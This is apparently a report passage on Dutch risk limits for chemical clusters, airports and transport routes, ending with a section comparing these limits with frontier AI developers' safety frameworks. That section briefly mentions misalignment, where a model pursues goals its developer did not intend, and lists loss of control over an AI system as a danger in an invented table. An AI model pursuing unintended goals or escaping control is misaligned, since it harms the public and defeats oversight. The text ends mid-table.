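As Ale explains, government agencies had been approaching risk differently, and the policy was meant to give them comparable measures and common maximums. Officials also wanted the policy to reflect the public's tendency to care more about a disaster's size than its probability. They hoped that limits agreed in parliament would end long legal disputes between neighbours and permit applicants, which were becoming a burden on the courts.

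The maximum individual risk near an industrial installation was a 1 in a million chance of death a year (Health Council of the Netherlands, *Risk is more than just a number*, 1996). The government considered anything higher intolerable. Risks below the maximum still had to be as low as reasonably achievable, a duty close to Britain's ALARP. The British upper level for a single large plant was a hundred times higher, so a risk that Dutch policy ruled out could fall in the middle of the British range.

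For societal risk, the Dutch line for an industrial establishment is

F = 0.001 / N² per year.

Under the Dutch limit, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be a hundred times rarer, to reflect the extra weight that the public gives to large disasters. The table compares this limit with the later British criterion for one major activity, extended to other death tolls with its usual slope.

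| Accidents that kill at least | Dutch line | British criterion, extended |
|---|---|---|
| 10 people | 1 in 100,000 a year | 1 in 1,000 a year |
| 100 people | 1 in 10 million a year | 1 in 10,000 a year |
| 1,000 people | 1 in a billion a year | 1 in 100,000 a year |

Because the Dutch line is so steep, a cluster exceeds it by more when accidents share a cause than when they are unrelated. Suppose that two plants each have a 1 in 10 million chance a year of an accident that kills 100 people, which is exactly the limit, and that the authority tests them together against the same line. If the accidents are unrelated, their combined frequency is twice the limit. If one flood causes both, 200 people die together once in 10 million years, which is four times the limit of once in 40 million years. Under a line with the British slope, the pair would exceed the limit by a factor of two in either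 case. An authority that uses such a steep line therefore has more reason than most to look for shared causes, but it will not see them if it tests each establishment separately.

Hardly anyone knew how large the risks were outside the chemical industry, so officials could not tell how the limits would affect planning and permits. The government decided to set a policy direction immediately and postpone binding rules until it knew more. Those rules came in a 2004 decree.

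### One source or everything together

RIVM summarised the policy as a rule that nobody should run a risk of death above 1 in a million a year. Taken literally, this limit would apply to a person's combined risk from all such sources, so the three plants at the start of this reference, with their total of 1.2 in a million, would exceed it. But RIVM also explained that, in practice, officials measured the risk that an activity added, and the Health Council gave the limit for an installation. On this reading, each of the three plants complies, with a risk less than half the limit.

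*Risicobeleid als basis voor normstelling in Nederland*, by Guinée, van der Zandt and van Leeuwen of the environment ministry, describes the limits for chemical substances in "Omgaan met risico's". For substances that can cause cancer at any dose, the policy set one maximum for an individual substance and another for cumulative exposure. The maximum concentration of one substance was the level that would cause one extra case of cancer among 10,000 people exposed for their whole lives. Spread over seventy years, that risk is about 1.4 in a million a year, close to the general limit.

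Dutch radiation policy allowed a dose of 0.04 millisievert a year from one source and ten times as much, 0.4 millisievert, from all sources together. Radiation policy was supposed to follow the general policy on risk. If the limit for one source corresponded to a risk of 1 in a million, and risk rises in proportion to dose, the limit for all sources corresponded to a risk of 1 in 100,000.

Under these two limits, ten sources each at the limit for one source would together reach the limit for all sources, as would twenty at half that level. The combined risk from the three plants in the example would exceed the limit for one source but be only 12 percent of the limit for all sources, which seems a sensible answer to the problem they pose.

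The two limits don't determine what an authority should do when an eleventh source complies with its own limit but brings the total to 11 in a million. The authority could refuse the new source or require all eleven operators to cut their risk by a little over 9 percent. It could also look for the cheapest reduction of 1 in a million at any of the sources and leave the operators to negotiate who pays for it.

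In most places, an authority could enforce the limit for one source and assume that the combined risk would stay within the limit for all sources together. Risk falls with distance, and few houses can have stood where ten plants each posed the highest permitted risk. The assumption is weakest in an area like Rijnmond, which had enough installations that someone had to check the combined risk.

It is also unclear whether the cumulative limit was meant to cover major accidents. Guinée and his colleagues' limits were for substances, and the radiation limits were for doses. The figure of 1 in 100,000 appears elsewhere in Dutch safety policy, but with other meanings. The Danish EPA describes it as an interim limit for existing establishments under the 2004 decree, which was a concession to single sites that could not yet meet 1 in a million.

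### What became of the combined limit

By the mid-1990s the government was planning to raise both radiation limits, to 0.1 millisievert for one source and 1 millisievert for all sources together. The limit for all sources would still be ten times the limit for one. On the same assumptions as before, the new limits would allow a risk of 2.5 in a million from one source and 25 in a million from all sources together. Vos, a member of parliament, complained that the increase abandoned the earlier decision to treat radiation like other environmental risks.

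The combined limit seems to have had little practical effect. In 1996 the Health Council of the Netherlands concluded that the policy had "insufficient instruments" for dealing with accumulated risk. It pointed out that people could be exposed to the same substance from several sources, as well as to radiation, noise and possible accidents. Experts had proposed ways to combine such burdens, including an index for zoning, but Dutch environmental policy had not yet used them. Officials could ask what a new activity would add to the existing risks in an area, and could apply a standstill principle, under which conditions should not get worse, but neither approach required them to know the total risk. Some thirty years after the policy began, the responsible ministry was still exploring how to take accumulated risk into account in ten of its policy areas.

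The council also described how separate decisions can add up to an intolerable risk, with the private car as its main example. Refineries should be easier to control, because there are few enough for an authority to deal with each one.

Dutch policy had another way to allow for accumulation, which did not require authorities to add up the risks or know the number of sources. It set a negligible level at 1 percent of the maximum, or 1 in 100 million a year for one source. As Guinée and colleagues explain, officials chose this large gap partly because the desired levels of protection were uncertain and partly because exposure to several substances at once is normal outside the laboratory. If every source reduced its risk to the negligible level, a hundred of them together would produce the risk that the policy allowed from one.

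However, this protection existed only where sources reached the negligible level, and nobody had to reach it straight away. Stallen and Spouge (1993), in *Industrial Accident (Safety-) Risk Management*, a guide for the United Nations' industrial development agency, defined safety as the presence of negligible risks but thought the realistic target for industry was a risk as low as reasonably practicable. Dutch policy based its "target values" on the negligible level, but the Health Council found that successive documents had used "target value" to mean anything from sustainability itself to a goal for the next ten or twenty years.

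By 1993 the fixed factor of a hundred between the limit and the negligible level was already in doubt, and the minister had promised to look at whether it should differ between policy areas. According to the Danish EPA, the 2004 decree set no negligible level below the limit for individual risk. An operator who met the limit still had to consider reasonable improvements, but no longer had a low fixed figure to work towards that would have left room for the risk from neighbouring installations.

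### Schiphol's shared total

At Schiphol, Amsterdam's main airport, many airlines contributed to a single total. Ale describes how policy there turned in the 1990s to a standstill rule, under which the summed weighted risk may not rise. This measure adds up the individual risk at the homes around the airport, so a hundred homes with a risk of 20 in a million count as much as a thousand homes with a risk of 2 in a million. No airline needs its own share of the permitted total, because the airport can keep the total down by choosing runways and routes and limiting the number of flights. If aircraft become half as likely to crash, however, traffic can double without breaking the rule, leaving the total risk to residents unchanged.

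The sum can also hide a change in who bears the risk. Suppose a new route halves the risk for the thousand homes, from 2 in a million to 1 in a million, and raises it for the hundred from 20 in a million to 30. The sum is unchanged, but the risk to a hundred families has risen by half. Protecting them would also require a limit on individual risk. By 2003 a new Aviation Act had one, but it was 1 in 100,000 a year, ten times the general limit. RIVM counted 19,000 people near airports whose risk was above 1 in a million, and the act made that legal. Some environmental groups had wanted to discuss whether air traffic should grow at all. The Health Council says this was never seriously discussed, so the option of doing nothing, which had troubled the LPG committee, hardly came up.

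### Different limits for different risks

By then the Health Council had objected that having one limit for every activity made it formally impossible to consider an activity's benefits when deciding whether its risk was tolerable. RIVM thought the uniform limit had worked well for many risks, and credited it with preventing society from shifting danger onto particular groups, such as people who live near chemical plants. But it saw that equal protection could become very expensive, and that the government was already making exceptions without a clear principle for them.

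RIVM proposed to keep 1 in a million as the starting point. Where meeting it would cost too much, politicians could look for cheaper measures or accept a higher risk, guided by what society had accepted from similar activities in the past. Activities would be compared on more than their death rates, including whether people took the risk voluntarily. RIVM admitted that this method needed more evidence. It has the same weakness as HSE's use of Canvey, since people may have lived with a past risk only because they had no choice.

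Higher limits for particular activities also leave less of the combined limit for other sources. If the combined limit is 1 in 100,000, the same as the airport limit, an airport at its limit uses all of it. A single filling station near the same house would then push the residents' total risk above the combined limit.

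## Dutch rules for industrial areas with several operators, 2004 to today

The fireworks explosion in Enschede in 2000 pushed the Dutch government to put its risk limits into law. In 1993 a minister had promised parliament a decree, but officials spent years disagreeing about which level of government should set the limits and how strictly they should bind town planners. The government published the External Safety (Establishments) Decree as Staatsblad's *Besluit externe veiligheid inrichtingen* (2004). Fireworks stores got separate rules.

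Before the decree, the limits were only policy. Courts used them as a starting point, but nobody was certain that they were binding, and they didn't always apply to both licensing and planning. For example, an authority licensing an LPG filling station had to keep it a certain distance from homes, but a council planning new homes had no duty to keep them away from the station. The decree applied the same limit to both decisions.

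### A limit for each establishment

The limit value is 1 in a million a year for "vulnerable" buildings, which include most homes, schools, hospitals and large offices. For small offices, most shops and scattered houses, the same figure is a target that authorities need weighty reasons to depart from. Authorities had three years to deal with existing vulnerable buildings where the risk was above 10 in a million, and until 2010 to reduce the risk at the rest to 1 in a million. More than nine in ten establishments needed no risk calculation, because officials could read a safe distance from a table.

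These duties fall on public authorities, not operators. An authority must observe the limit when it grants a permit or adopts a land-use plan, so the limit has no effect where no such decision is made. This was a gap in 2004, because in 85 percent of the municipalities that researchers had examined, about half of the land-use plans were out of date, and a council without an up-to-date plan could not refuse a building permit on grounds of risk.

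The decree defines individual risk for a person who stays in one place all the time, without protection, and counts only accidents inside the establishment itself, not those at neighbouring plants. The explanatory note confirms that the decree sets no standard for cumulative risk and that its limits apply to each establishment separately. The three plants in the opening example therefore comply.

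The government deliberately left out cumulative risk. It had assumed that the combined risk from neighbouring establishments would not exceed the limit for existing situations, 10 in a million, and it said that experience had confirmed this. It accepted that limits on combined risk were technically possible but thought them too hard to apply and enforce, because companies would have to exchange data, authorities would have much more paperwork, and the resulting situations would be difficult to control.

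Dutch radiation policy had used the same ratio, setting its limit for all sources together at ten times the limit for one source. Here the ratio was only an expectation, and the note's passage on cumulative risk gives no figures for it. The general limit of 10 in a million was also due to lapse by 2010.

The argument about workload is better, although calculating the total was not the main obstacle, since SAFETI had been designed to add up the risks of a whole port. It is harder to decide who has to act when every operator complies and the total is still too high. The decree left this to the authorities, which may consider cumulative risk when assessing a permit or a plan but have no numerical standard to test it against.

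The total risk can also rise without any plant exceeding its limit. Under general environmental law, conditions that are better than a standard requires normally become the new standard. The decree excludes this rule because it would have blocked every expansion that raised the risk and every new development nearby. Three plants that each pose a risk of 0.2 in a million at a house may therefore each increase that risk to 1 in a million, raising the total from 0.6 to 3 in a million.

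Societal risk has no legal limit. The authority compares each establishment's societal risk with guideline values, which match the line in the earlier policy. It then lets the regional fire service advise before justifying its decision. The calculation leaves out people on nearby roads and, according to the note, can underestimate the number of victims.

Workers at neighbouring hazardous establishments get less protection than residents, although in a cluster they may be the people closest to the danger. The authority has to consider them when it justifies the societal risk, but the limit on individual risk does not apply to the buildings they work in.

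Domino effects enter the figures, at least indirectly. The calculation rules state when an analyst must include an accident that starts at another establishment, so a neighbour can raise the risk that an operator must keep below the limit.

### One line around an industrial area

Authorities can also draw a safety contour (*veiligheidscontour*) around a whole industrial area. The environmental permitting authority sets the contour, and the land-use planning authority must agree to it. When they set it, no establishment's risk at the contour may exceed 1 in a million under its existing permit. They may also take into account expected growth, cumulative risk and ways to reduce societal risk. Operators must provide the data they have, but the rules in the Staatsblad exempt them from supplying anything that would require new calculations.

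Where there is a contour, officials apply the limit to a plant's risk at the contour instead of at the nearest vulnerable building, and they no longer test the risk inside it. Adviesgroep SAVE's *Kwantitatieve risicoanalyse Bestemmingsplan Scheurkade* (2014) explains this for Botlek, part of Rotterdam's port. In return, new homes, offices and shops may not be built inside the contour unless they have a "functional link" with the area or its hazardous firms.

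The Waalhaven, a harbour area in Rotterdam that mainly handles containers on short sea routes, is one example. The executives of the province of Zuid-Holland and the city of Rotterdam proposed its safety contour in *Ontwerpbesluit tot vaststelling van de Veiligheidscontour Waalhaven* (2016). Rotterdam's city council, as the planning authority, had to agree. The regional emergency services and the port company helped prepare the decision. According to Provincie Zuid-Holland's *Kennisgeving veiligheidscontour Waalhaven* (2018), the executives adopted the contour on 15 May 2018 without changing the draft.

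The authorities wanted to end a first come, first served system. A port company could expand until its 1 in a million line reached the nearest vulnerable building, and a developer could build up to a company's current line. Whoever moved first limited what the other could do later. The contour sets the limit for both sides in advance.

Officials began with the risk lines that existing permits allowed, because the contour had to leave room for them. They then estimated the largest lines that new firms on redeveloped sites might produce, and added room for existing firms to grow. They also left a margin for changes in the calculation method, because earlier changes had moved firms' lines even when nothing at the firms had changed.

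| Place | Position | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Large shared office building on the Droogdokweg | Outside | Its tenants need have no connection with the port |
| Allotment gardens beside it | Inside | An existing terminal's 1 in a million line already crosses them |
| RDM campus and a planned floating hotel | Outside | Vulnerable buildings with no functional link |
| Piers in the eastern Waalhaven | Outside | The land-use plan allows large offices there |

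The gardeners were the difficult case. Officials decided that the terminal, Uniport, was in the right place, but they found nowhere else in the neighbourhood for the gardens. The gardens could stay because existing buildings and sites in the less protected category may remain inside a contour. The emergency services advised on alarms and shelter in case of a toxic cloud. If the gardens close, only something linked to the port may replace them.

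The draft decision describes the contour as a boundary for the risks of individual establishments, so it does not divide a permitted total among the firms. A land-use plan can reserve room for growth, but according to the decree's explanatory note, this gives no operator a right to that room, because the authority allocates it through permits. However, a firm that uses the room does not leave less of it for the others. If three terminals each have a risk of 1 in a million at the same point on the line, the total there is 3 in a million, and a fourth terminal could still get a permit that raises the total to 4 in a million.

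An authority concerned about the combined risk may consider it when drawing the line, but moving the line further out helps only if the firms don't grow into the extra space. When the draft explains how officials placed the Waalhaven line, it mentions present and future firms, planned buildings and the calculation method, but not combined risk.

Inside the contour, the limit on individual risk does not apply to vulnerable buildings with a functional link to the port. The contour therefore gives residents a clear boundary partly by allowing a higher risk for port workers. Rotterdam's account of the area's societal risk, *Groepsrisicoverantwoording ontwerpbestemmingsplan Waal-Eemhaven* (2016), acknowledges that offices with many people could stand close to hazardous firms, which could raise societal risk. This is a serious concern because any business that mainly supplies goods, services or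 staff to firms in the port counts as functionally linked.

The same document compares each source of societal risk separately with its guideline value. The risk from rail transport is at most 0.35 times the guideline value, the risk from road transport is at most 0.49 times, and the risk from the gas pipelines is less than a tenth. The document finds each acceptable. The highest figures for rail and road come from different places, so they can't simply be added, but separate comparisons don't show the total risk to a neighbourhood near several sources.

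Provincie Zuid-Holland has since adopted clustering as a policy for the whole port. It reports that safety contours now cover the entire port and industrial complex, and argues that clustering frees land elsewhere for housing and allows better transport links for the firms.

### Chemelot's umbrella permit

Chemelot, an 800-hectare chemical complex in the southern province of Limburg, has gone further than Rotterdam by putting many companies under one permit. The chemical company DSM once ran every chemical plant on the site, then sold them. More than 150 companies and institutions now work there, and eleven of the companies handle enough hazardous material to fall under the major-accident rules. Homes in Sittard-Geleen, Stein and Beek lie next to the site.

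The companies kept one environmental permit for the whole complex. A partnership called Chemelot Site Permit (CSP) holds the permit and has formal powers over the companies' compliance with it. The companies therefore have to cooperate, unlike those in an ordinary cluster. *Chemistry in cooperation* (2018), a report by the Dutch Safety Board, an independent accident investigator, describes the permit as the country's only umbrella permit for a chemical cluster of this size.

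The permit also seems to change what the 2004 limit covers. The limit applies to each establishment, so if the umbrella permit makes the complex one establishment, its companies share a single limit. For a house exposed to risk from all eleven major-hazard companies, separate limits would allow a total of up to 11 in a million, while a shared limit would allow 1 in a million. The shared limit would cap the companies' combined risk, which the decree did not do for neighbours with separate permits. But somebody would still have to decide how much of that risk each company may cause, and the Board's description of CSP's powers does not mention dividing it.

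The Board investigated because of four serious incidents at the complex in 2016, one of which killed a worker, and several others in 2015. It found poor maintenance, inadequate work instructions and risks that companies had underestimated or missed. Companies had not learned from similar incidents. Several plants dated from the 1960s and 1970s, and their operators had only a limited view of what was happening inside them. Neither the companies nor the authorities showed much urgency about applying newer technology.

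While the Board was finishing its work, another incident at one company affected its neighbour. On 31 May 2018 OCI Nitrogen released ammonia through a chimney while starting up its melamine plant. The company had expected a release, but it was larger than normal, and the weather brought the ammonia down on the neighbouring Fibrant plant, where hundreds of people were doing maintenance. The size of the release became clear only after some of them fell ill.

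The Board wanted the law to keep allowing umbrella permits. It thought that the combination of formal powers and close working relationships had proved its value, for instance in emergency response and in helping companies comply with complicated rules. But it criticized CSP and the companies for mostly aiming to comply with existing rules. It asked them to set higher safety goals, to identify and reduce their shared risks together, and to bring independent critics into the management of the site.

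Inspectors also had no explicit way to monitor the risks that companies under one site permit pose to each other. The umbrella permit had joined these companies legally, but some rules for neighbouring companies are written for firms that are legally separate. The Board asked the minister to make sure that authorities treat domino effects between companies under one permit much as they do between separately licensed firms.

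The province of Limburg had conflicting roles at Chemelot. It supervised safety there, but it also wanted the complex to grow, funded projects there and owned shares in the research campus inside it. About 2,500 people worked or studied on the campus, close to the chemical plants. The Board found that nobody had openly weighed the campus's benefits against the danger to these people. It advised the province to set stricter safety goals than the law required and to make further growth depend on progress towards them. An authority responsible for a site's total risk needs to be able to refuse growth, which is harder when it also promotes and invests in the site.

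### Clustered by planners, inspected one by one

The Netherlands has six large chemical clusters, and government policy is to invest in them and help them grow. But *Safety in (Petro)Chemical Clusters and Stand-Alone Companies* (van Nunen, Swuste and colleagues, 2020) reports that there was little scientific evidence that clustered companies are safer than companies with no hazardous neighbours. The researchers interviewed 67 experts, studied documents and received 11 responses to a questionnaire sent to inspection services. They could identify what affects safety with these methods, but not measure whether clusters are safer. One of the four researchers worked for OCI Nitrogen, which gave the team inside knowledge of Chemelot but also a stake in the subject.

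Their main criticism was that provincial authorities deliberately concentrate hazardous companies in certain areas to protect people elsewhere, but then inspect each company as if it stood alone. The policy may make the surroundings safer without making the cluster safer, and other companies often work inside the cluster.

Clustered and isolated companies have the same worst credible accidents: fires, explosions and toxic releases. In a cluster, these can also injure people at neighbouring companies or start a second accident there. If companies share electricity, steam or raw materials, one company's failure may also force its neighbours to shut down. Stopping and restarting a chemical plant is riskier than running it normally, though not necessarily dangerous. Studies that look only at fires and explosions spreading between sites could miss this risk.

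Even companies legally required to exchange information about domino accidents knew little about each other's possible accidents. Most of the exchange happened on paper and was superficial. The duty applies only between establishments, so it does not cover companies that are legally part of the same establishment, or a hazardous company just below the threshold for the major-accident rules. A firm can also leave those rules by transferring some of its activities to a neighbour, although the site may be no less dangerous.

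Most joint work dealt with responding to accidents. Companies shared fire brigades, alarms and shelters, but they rarely analysed risks together or audited each other's safety. Van Nunen and colleagues recommended that they do both, and thought an overarching body could clarify responsibilities.

They also found reasons why companies might resist such a body. It could reduce their autonomy, slow down decisions or conflict with orders from a parent company. Companies may see each other as competitors if their products are similar, or see little to gain from working together if their products are very different. Sharing costs is difficult when some members benefit more than others. Chemelot had an advantage because its companies grew out of one owner and still depended on each other, so its experience is weaker evidence of what a site body could achieve among rivals that have never shared a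 site or an owner.

### A shared ceiling for each transport route

Dutch law does limit the combined risk from several companies when they move dangerous goods along the same route. The national network for this transport, Basisnet, consists of designated roads, railways and waterways, each with a risk ceiling. RIVM's *Reference Manual Bevt Risk Assessment* (2023) describes the rules as they stood before 2024. A ceiling is a line beside the route at which the individual risk may not exceed a specified value, even if traffic grows.

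The calculation covers all the dangerous goods on the route, whoever carries them. If one railway company runs more tank wagons of ammonia, less room remains under the ceiling for everyone. A safety contour differs mainly in that each firm is allowed the same risk at the line regardless of what its neighbours do.

The managers of the railways, roads and waterways must report how many shipments of dangerous goods pass along them. The minister must then analyse the risks and report on them, but learns the total only after the traffic has moved. The rules that RIVM sets out give no carrier its own share of the ceiling. If four carriers use all the room under a ceiling and a fifth starts using the line, the total traffic exceeds the ceiling, but no carrier has broken a limit of its own. Such a ceiling can protect residents only if someone has the power to reroute or restrict traffic and is willing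 to use it.

Basisnet also gives planners a fixed boundary. A council that wants to build homes beside a route can look up the distance at which individual risk may be no more than 1 in a million, without having to calculate that risk. The distance depends on the traffic ceiling, so the council doesn't have to revise its plans each time the number of trains changes. Within 200 metres of the route, it generally has to consider societal risk as well.

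The ceilings rest on forecasts, which can leave a great deal of spare room or almost none. For inland shipping, the forecasters concluded that traffic would have to grow to an unrealistic level before a 1 in a million line appeared on the banks. They assumed no chlorine trains on the Rotterdam port railway, because each shipment would need an exemption. Rotterdam's own environmental study expected a few tank containers of chlorine anyway, but considered them too few to matter. Even that would be far less than the 154,000 tonnes a year that trains once carried into the port area.

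The network adds up risks from different carriers, but not from every source near a house. For a house between a railway and a chemical plant, one limit applies to the traffic and another to the plant.

### The law since 2024

The Environment and Planning Act, which took effect on 1 January 2024, replaced the 2004 decree but kept its central rule that vulnerable buildings may not stand inside a 1 in a million risk line. It also replaced the safety contour with a "risk area for external safety", which a municipality designates in its environmental plan.

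For accidents that could kill many people at once, authorities now use focus areas for fire, explosion and toxic clouds. A focus area shows where people indoors would not be protected enough from an accident without extra measures. Authorities can still allow building there, but they have to consider whether they should. A council can see from overlapping focus areas that several possible accidents threaten the same street, but it cannot add up their frequencies because focus areas don't include them.

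The law also requires analysts to use Safeti-NL, a restricted version of the program that grew out of the Rijnmond work. In August 2024 the government drafted a change from version 8 to version 9.2, to start in 2025. The explanation in the State Secretary for Infrastructure and Water Management's *Amendment of Safeti-NL and Calculation Requirement for Environmental Safety* (2024) shows how much a new version can matter even when nothing changes at a plant.

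Consultants compared the old calculation with a nearly final version of the new one for 59 companies. They picked 40 because the changes might affect the results for their substances, such as chlorine and ammonia, and chose the other 19 at random. The area inside the 1 in a million line grew for 19 companies and shrank or stayed the same for the rest. In one case, the growth brought a vulnerable building inside the line, so the operator would have to reduce the risk or, as a last resort, the municipality would have to change its plan for the building.

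One building is a small effect, and the selection of companies makes it hard to say how common such changes would be nationally. But the exercise supports the decision to leave some margin in the Waalhaven contour. If officials had drawn the contour exactly around the firms' calculated risks, a software update alone could have put a firm over its limit.

### The dispute over one prescribed calculation

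The government prescribed one method for calculating risk because consultants using different programs got significantly different results, as a study published in 2001 showed. The legal limit decides whether somebody may build a house or expand a factory, so the choice of consultant could be worth a lot of money. The government chose the program Safeti-NL in 2006 and made it compulsory in 2008, together with a manual that specifies which accidents to consider and how often to assume they happen.

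Uijt de Haag, Gooijer and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluation of the Use of the Prescribed Quantitative Risk Assessment Method*, reported that the prescribed method had largely achieved its purpose. Results were more uniform, authorities could check the input files themselves, and operators and officials argued less. A company could use a better model for its own site if it proved the model was better and made it available to others, so competitors with the same conditions could use it too. The researchers worked for RIVM, which runs the system, but they were open about its weaknesses.

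The manual achieves uniformity by treating plants as simpler than they are. It assumes that a storage tank can fail in only three ways, by bursting at once, emptying in ten minutes or leaking through a 10-millimetre hole. With so few accidents in the calculation, the calculated risk may hardly change over hundreds of metres, and a small change in the input can move the legal line a long way. Suppose the risk falls evenly from 1.1 to 0.9 in a million over 300 metres. The 1 in a million line is then at 150 metres. If the estimated failure frequencies rise by 10 percent, the line moves to about 286 metres, although each resident's calculated risk has risen by only 10 percent.

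Fixed failure frequencies also make it hard to credit an operator for preventing accidents. Users considered this an important drawback, especially when an operator offered new safety measures to solve a planning problem. If authorities used such calculations to divide a cluster's permitted risk, a company might gain more room under the limit by storing less, but not by running its plant better.

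The software was also so widely available that many users had little practice with it, and the quality of their work varied a lot. By 2010 about 190 organisations had a licence, which required one employee to take a four-day course, but the country needed only about 250 risk assessments a year. A standard program can make results look comparable even when an inexperienced analyst has described the plant wrongly.

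*Risk evaluation in Dutch land-use planning* (van Xanten, Pietersen and colleagues, 2014) criticised the method more strongly, arguing that relying on a fixed calculation is itself a risk. The paper tested the method on an explosion at an LPG filling station in which a tank bursts and its liquid contents boil off all at once, a kind of accident that had shaped Dutch policy since the 1970s. It found serious deficiencies in how the method modelled the explosion, and concluded that the method gave no reliable picture of safety or of how to improve it. It argued that decisions should draw on more information than the two calculated risks.

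One case study is a narrow basis for rejecting the method for every substance, but the criticism is hard to dismiss because Uijt de Haag and colleagues had themselves warned that users may treat the results as accurate and ignore the uncertainty. The program was also slow to incorporate new science. Every update required a change in the law and a survey of the buildings and companies it would affect, so even a correct change could be expensive enough to delay.

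When a common method is used across a cluster, the results are expressed in the same terms and can be added. But if the method overstates the risk of LPG more than that of chlorine, it will still distort each operator's share of the total. Uneven errors could have the same effect at Canvey and in Rijnmond.

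## How risk limits for frontier AI are set today

A Dutch chemical plant's permit depends on a calculated yearly chance of death at someone's home. Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, mostly set their own limits, based on what a system can do. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, a group of AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks, policies that state which dangers a developer tests for and what it will do when it finds them. Twelve had published one by the end of 2025.

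### Capability thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains a typical rule. The company must maintain certain protections if one of its models could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. The protections include filters on dangerous requests, checks on the trusted users Anthropic exempts from those filters, and security against theft of the model. The level of ability that triggers the rule is called a capability threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas of dangerous capability, including biological and chemical.

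*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) contrasts capability thresholds with the limits used in aviation. In the United States, a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing may occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. A capability threshold indicates that harm is possible, but does not account for much of what makes harm likely, such as how many people are trying to cause it.

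Suppose 200 people a year try to get a model to help them build a weapon. The safeguards fail against one in 1,000 of them, and one in 100 of those who get through causes a disaster. The model would contribute to a disaster about once every 500 years. A capability test provides evidence only about the last step, how likely someone is to succeed with the model's help. If twice as many people try, the risk doubles even though the model is the same.

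Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, propose a way to connect capability to risk. The developer starts with a risk tolerance, a level of risk that it must not exceed, and works out how well its safeguards must perform at each level of capability to stay within it. In one example, the tolerance is one disaster in 500 years, and a new model raises an attacker's chance of success from 1 in 100 to 5 in 100. The safeguards can then fail against at most one attacker in 5,000.

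Many of these figures would have to come from experts' estimates. Campos and colleagues, for instance, suggest asking specialists which cybersecurity task a model would have to master to raise a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large company by ten percentage points. The answers would probably be less reliable than failure rates for storage tanks, which analysts can at least base on records of past leaks.

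### What the 2025 assessment found

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria taken from the scheme of Campos and colleagues. A score of 0 percent means the framework does not mention the subject, and 100 percent means it makes an exemplary commitment. Firm promises score higher than phrases such as "may consider". Two researchers scored the frameworks first, and two others checked the scores for consistency. The median framework scored 18 percent overall, and the highest-scoring, Anthropic's, scored 34 percent.

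Scores for setting a risk tolerance were lower still, with only three developers above 10 percent. The table compares them with Google DeepMind.

| Developer | Harm described in the framework | Score for setting a tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Specific catastrophic outcomes for each danger, such as widespread economic damage from scams | 22% |
| OpenAI | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars | 16% |
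| xAI | More than 100 deaths or over $1 billion of damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism | 13% |
| Google DeepMind | "Heightened risk of severe harm", without a definition | Below 10% |

None of the twelve developers stated a tolerance that combined the severity of harm with its probability. HSE's criterion for a major industrial site specifies both fifty deaths and a frequency of 1 in 5,000 a year. xAI gives a number of deaths but no frequency, so nobody could plot its limit as a point on an FN graph. An authority could not add up the permitted risk from two developers, because their frameworks give no frequencies. Almost no developer described seeking outside guidance on what level of risk to accept.

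The scores measure what companies promise in their frameworks, and a company may be more or less careful in practice. For example, xAI released Grok 4 without a report on its test results, although its framework had promised to share them. The assessors applied a standard that three of them had helped to write, and their organisation, SaferAI, had advised on one of the twelve frameworks. But the absence of probabilities doesn't depend on the scoring, because readers can check the frameworks themselves.

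Stelling and colleagues called their standard aspirational. Even a developer that adopted the best practices of all its peers would score only 39 percent for analysing and evaluating risk, the lowest of the four areas they assessed. They suggested that the methods developers need to do this may not exist yet.

Anthropic has since rewritten the framework that the assessors scored, replacing version 2.2, from May 2025, with version 3.0 in February 2026. Version 3.4 took effect in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) said its existing framework was still the foundation of its approach, and published a second document on how its practices match legal requirements in California and the European Union. Google DeepMind and xAI revised their frameworks during the assessment and lost marks as a result. DeepMind, for instance, had defined one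 threshold partly as AI research going about twice as fast as before, and then removed the figure.

Anthropic's current policy gives no maximum probability of a catastrophe either, but it requires a report every three to six months on the risks from all the company's publicly released models and some that it uses only internally, much as a safety report covers every installation on an operator's site. The main conclusions of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) include verbal ratings of the risk from misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. The report rates the expected harm from known misalignment as "low" and calls severe, pervasive misalignment that the company has failed to notice "very unlikely".

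### Adding up dangers and adding up developers

The total risk from AI can mean either the risk from all the dangers of one system or the risk of one danger from all developers. The figures in the invented example below are the number of disasters per million years in which at least 1,000 people die. For simplicity, each developer in the example has one system, and the disasters are separate events.

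| Danger | Developer A | Developer B | Developer C | All developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological attack | 40 | 30 | 50 | 120 |
| Cyberattack on infrastructure | 20 | 50 | 10 | 80 |
| Loss of control over the system | 30 | 10 | 30 | 70 |
| All dangers | 90 | 90 | 90 | 270 |

If a regulator allows each developer a risk of 100, three developers with a risk of 90 each all comply, but the public faces a total of 270. Biological attacks account for 120 of that total, which is more than the regulator allows any one developer for all dangers combined.

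Ziosi and colleagues discuss how to combine the different risks of one developer's system. They point out that these risks can be very different. A cyberattack may cost money, a biological attack may kill people, and manipulation may erode trust, so no single unit suits them all. A developer could give each risk a weight and add them up, or accept more of one risk in return for an equal reduction in another. There is little research on whether these methods work for frontier AI. It is also unclear whether one unacceptable risk should rule out a system whose other risks are low.

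They discuss the build-up of risk across developers separately and more briefly, when covering the baselines that companies use. They list finding a measure of risk that is comparable between developers and "sensitive to ecosystem-level risk accumulation" as an open problem. Developer A could combine its own dangers correctly and report 90 without knowing that the total across developers was 270.

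Choosing a unit should be easier when adding up one danger across developers, because the harm is of the same kind. But the analyst would need information from competing companies and would have to know whether an attacker who fails with one model then tries the others.

### When a rival has already released a similar system

Several developers take account of their rivals through marginal risk, the risk that a system adds to existing risk. If an attacker can get the same help from a rival's model, a company may protect nobody by withholding its own. Stelling and colleagues found marginal-risk clauses in several frameworks, and Fortune (2025) reported on OpenAI's clause when the company introduced it.

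| Developer | What the framework allows | Effect of a rival's similar system |
|---|---|---|
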